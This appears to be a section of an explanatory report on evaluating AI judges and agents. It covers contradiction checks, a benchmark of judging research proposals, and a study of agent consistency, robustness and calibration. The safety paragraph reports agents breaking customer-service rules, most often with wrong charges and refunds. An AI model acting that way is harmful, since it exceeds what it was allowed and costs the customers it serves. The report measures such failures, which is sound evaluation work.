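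Checking a judge for contradictions can reveal some of its errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model should accept exactly one, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Like a parity bit, the method catches a single error but misses a double one. A model that gets both claims wrong accepts the false one and rejects the true one, so its answers are as consistent as a correct pair. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs out of a hundred. In six of those pairs they also accept the true one, so the check catches six shared errors and misses four. The check will catch almost nothing in a model trained to be consistent, because such a model will seldom contradict itself.

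Research proposals are a harder test, because even experts disagree about them. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. That is about 55 pairs, only about two standard deviations above the 46 expected from guessing. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, so skill at work that a program can check does not seem to carry over to this kind of judgement.

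*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested how well ten models could judge how innovative published papers were. Most did better when they had tools for looking up publication data. However, the benchmark derives its scores from publication data, so part of the improvement may come from access to similar evidence rather than better judgement.

### Reliability beyond the average success rate

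Judges or agents with the same average success rate can still behave very differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used categories from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define 12 measures. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, calculate its share of successes *p̂*, and average (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks. The score is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and near 0 if every run has a 50% chance of success.

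Consider two agents that both succeed 80 per cent of the time. The first always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. The second has an 80 per cent chance on every task:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved five times out of five | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved by a majority of three attempts | 80% | 90% |

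Voting improves the second agent because its failures are random. Voting does not help the first agent, which fails the same 20 tasks every time, but a user can learn not to give it those tasks. An operator cannot tell from a single benchmark score which remedy to choose.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. They used two benchmarks, one with 165 research and web-browsing tasks and one with 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Outcomes varied from run to run even at temperature 0 (for models that allow the setting). Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can attempt a task in more ways.

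The robustness tests made a fifth of the agents' tool calls fail, changed the format of the data, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Each score is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy. Most models handled failed tool calls and new formats well but did noticeably worse with some rewordings. An operator who tests an agent with only one wording of the instructions would miss this drop in accuracy.

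Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. After each task, the agents rated their own confidence. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. They were not consistently better at giving successes higher ratings than failures, and on the web-browsing tasks some of the newest models were worse. These are separate abilities. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of its tasks and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a company decide which cases to pass to a person.

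Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. Another language model decided what counted as a violation, which they list as a limitation, so any mistakes it made would affect these figures.

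The study covers only two benchmarks, with one way of running the agents on each, and stronger models have appeared since. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the customer-service benchmark's 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Including the faulty tasks made the agents seem worse at judging their own success, because an agent that solved a task and was confident about it counted as overconfident when the answer key was wrong.
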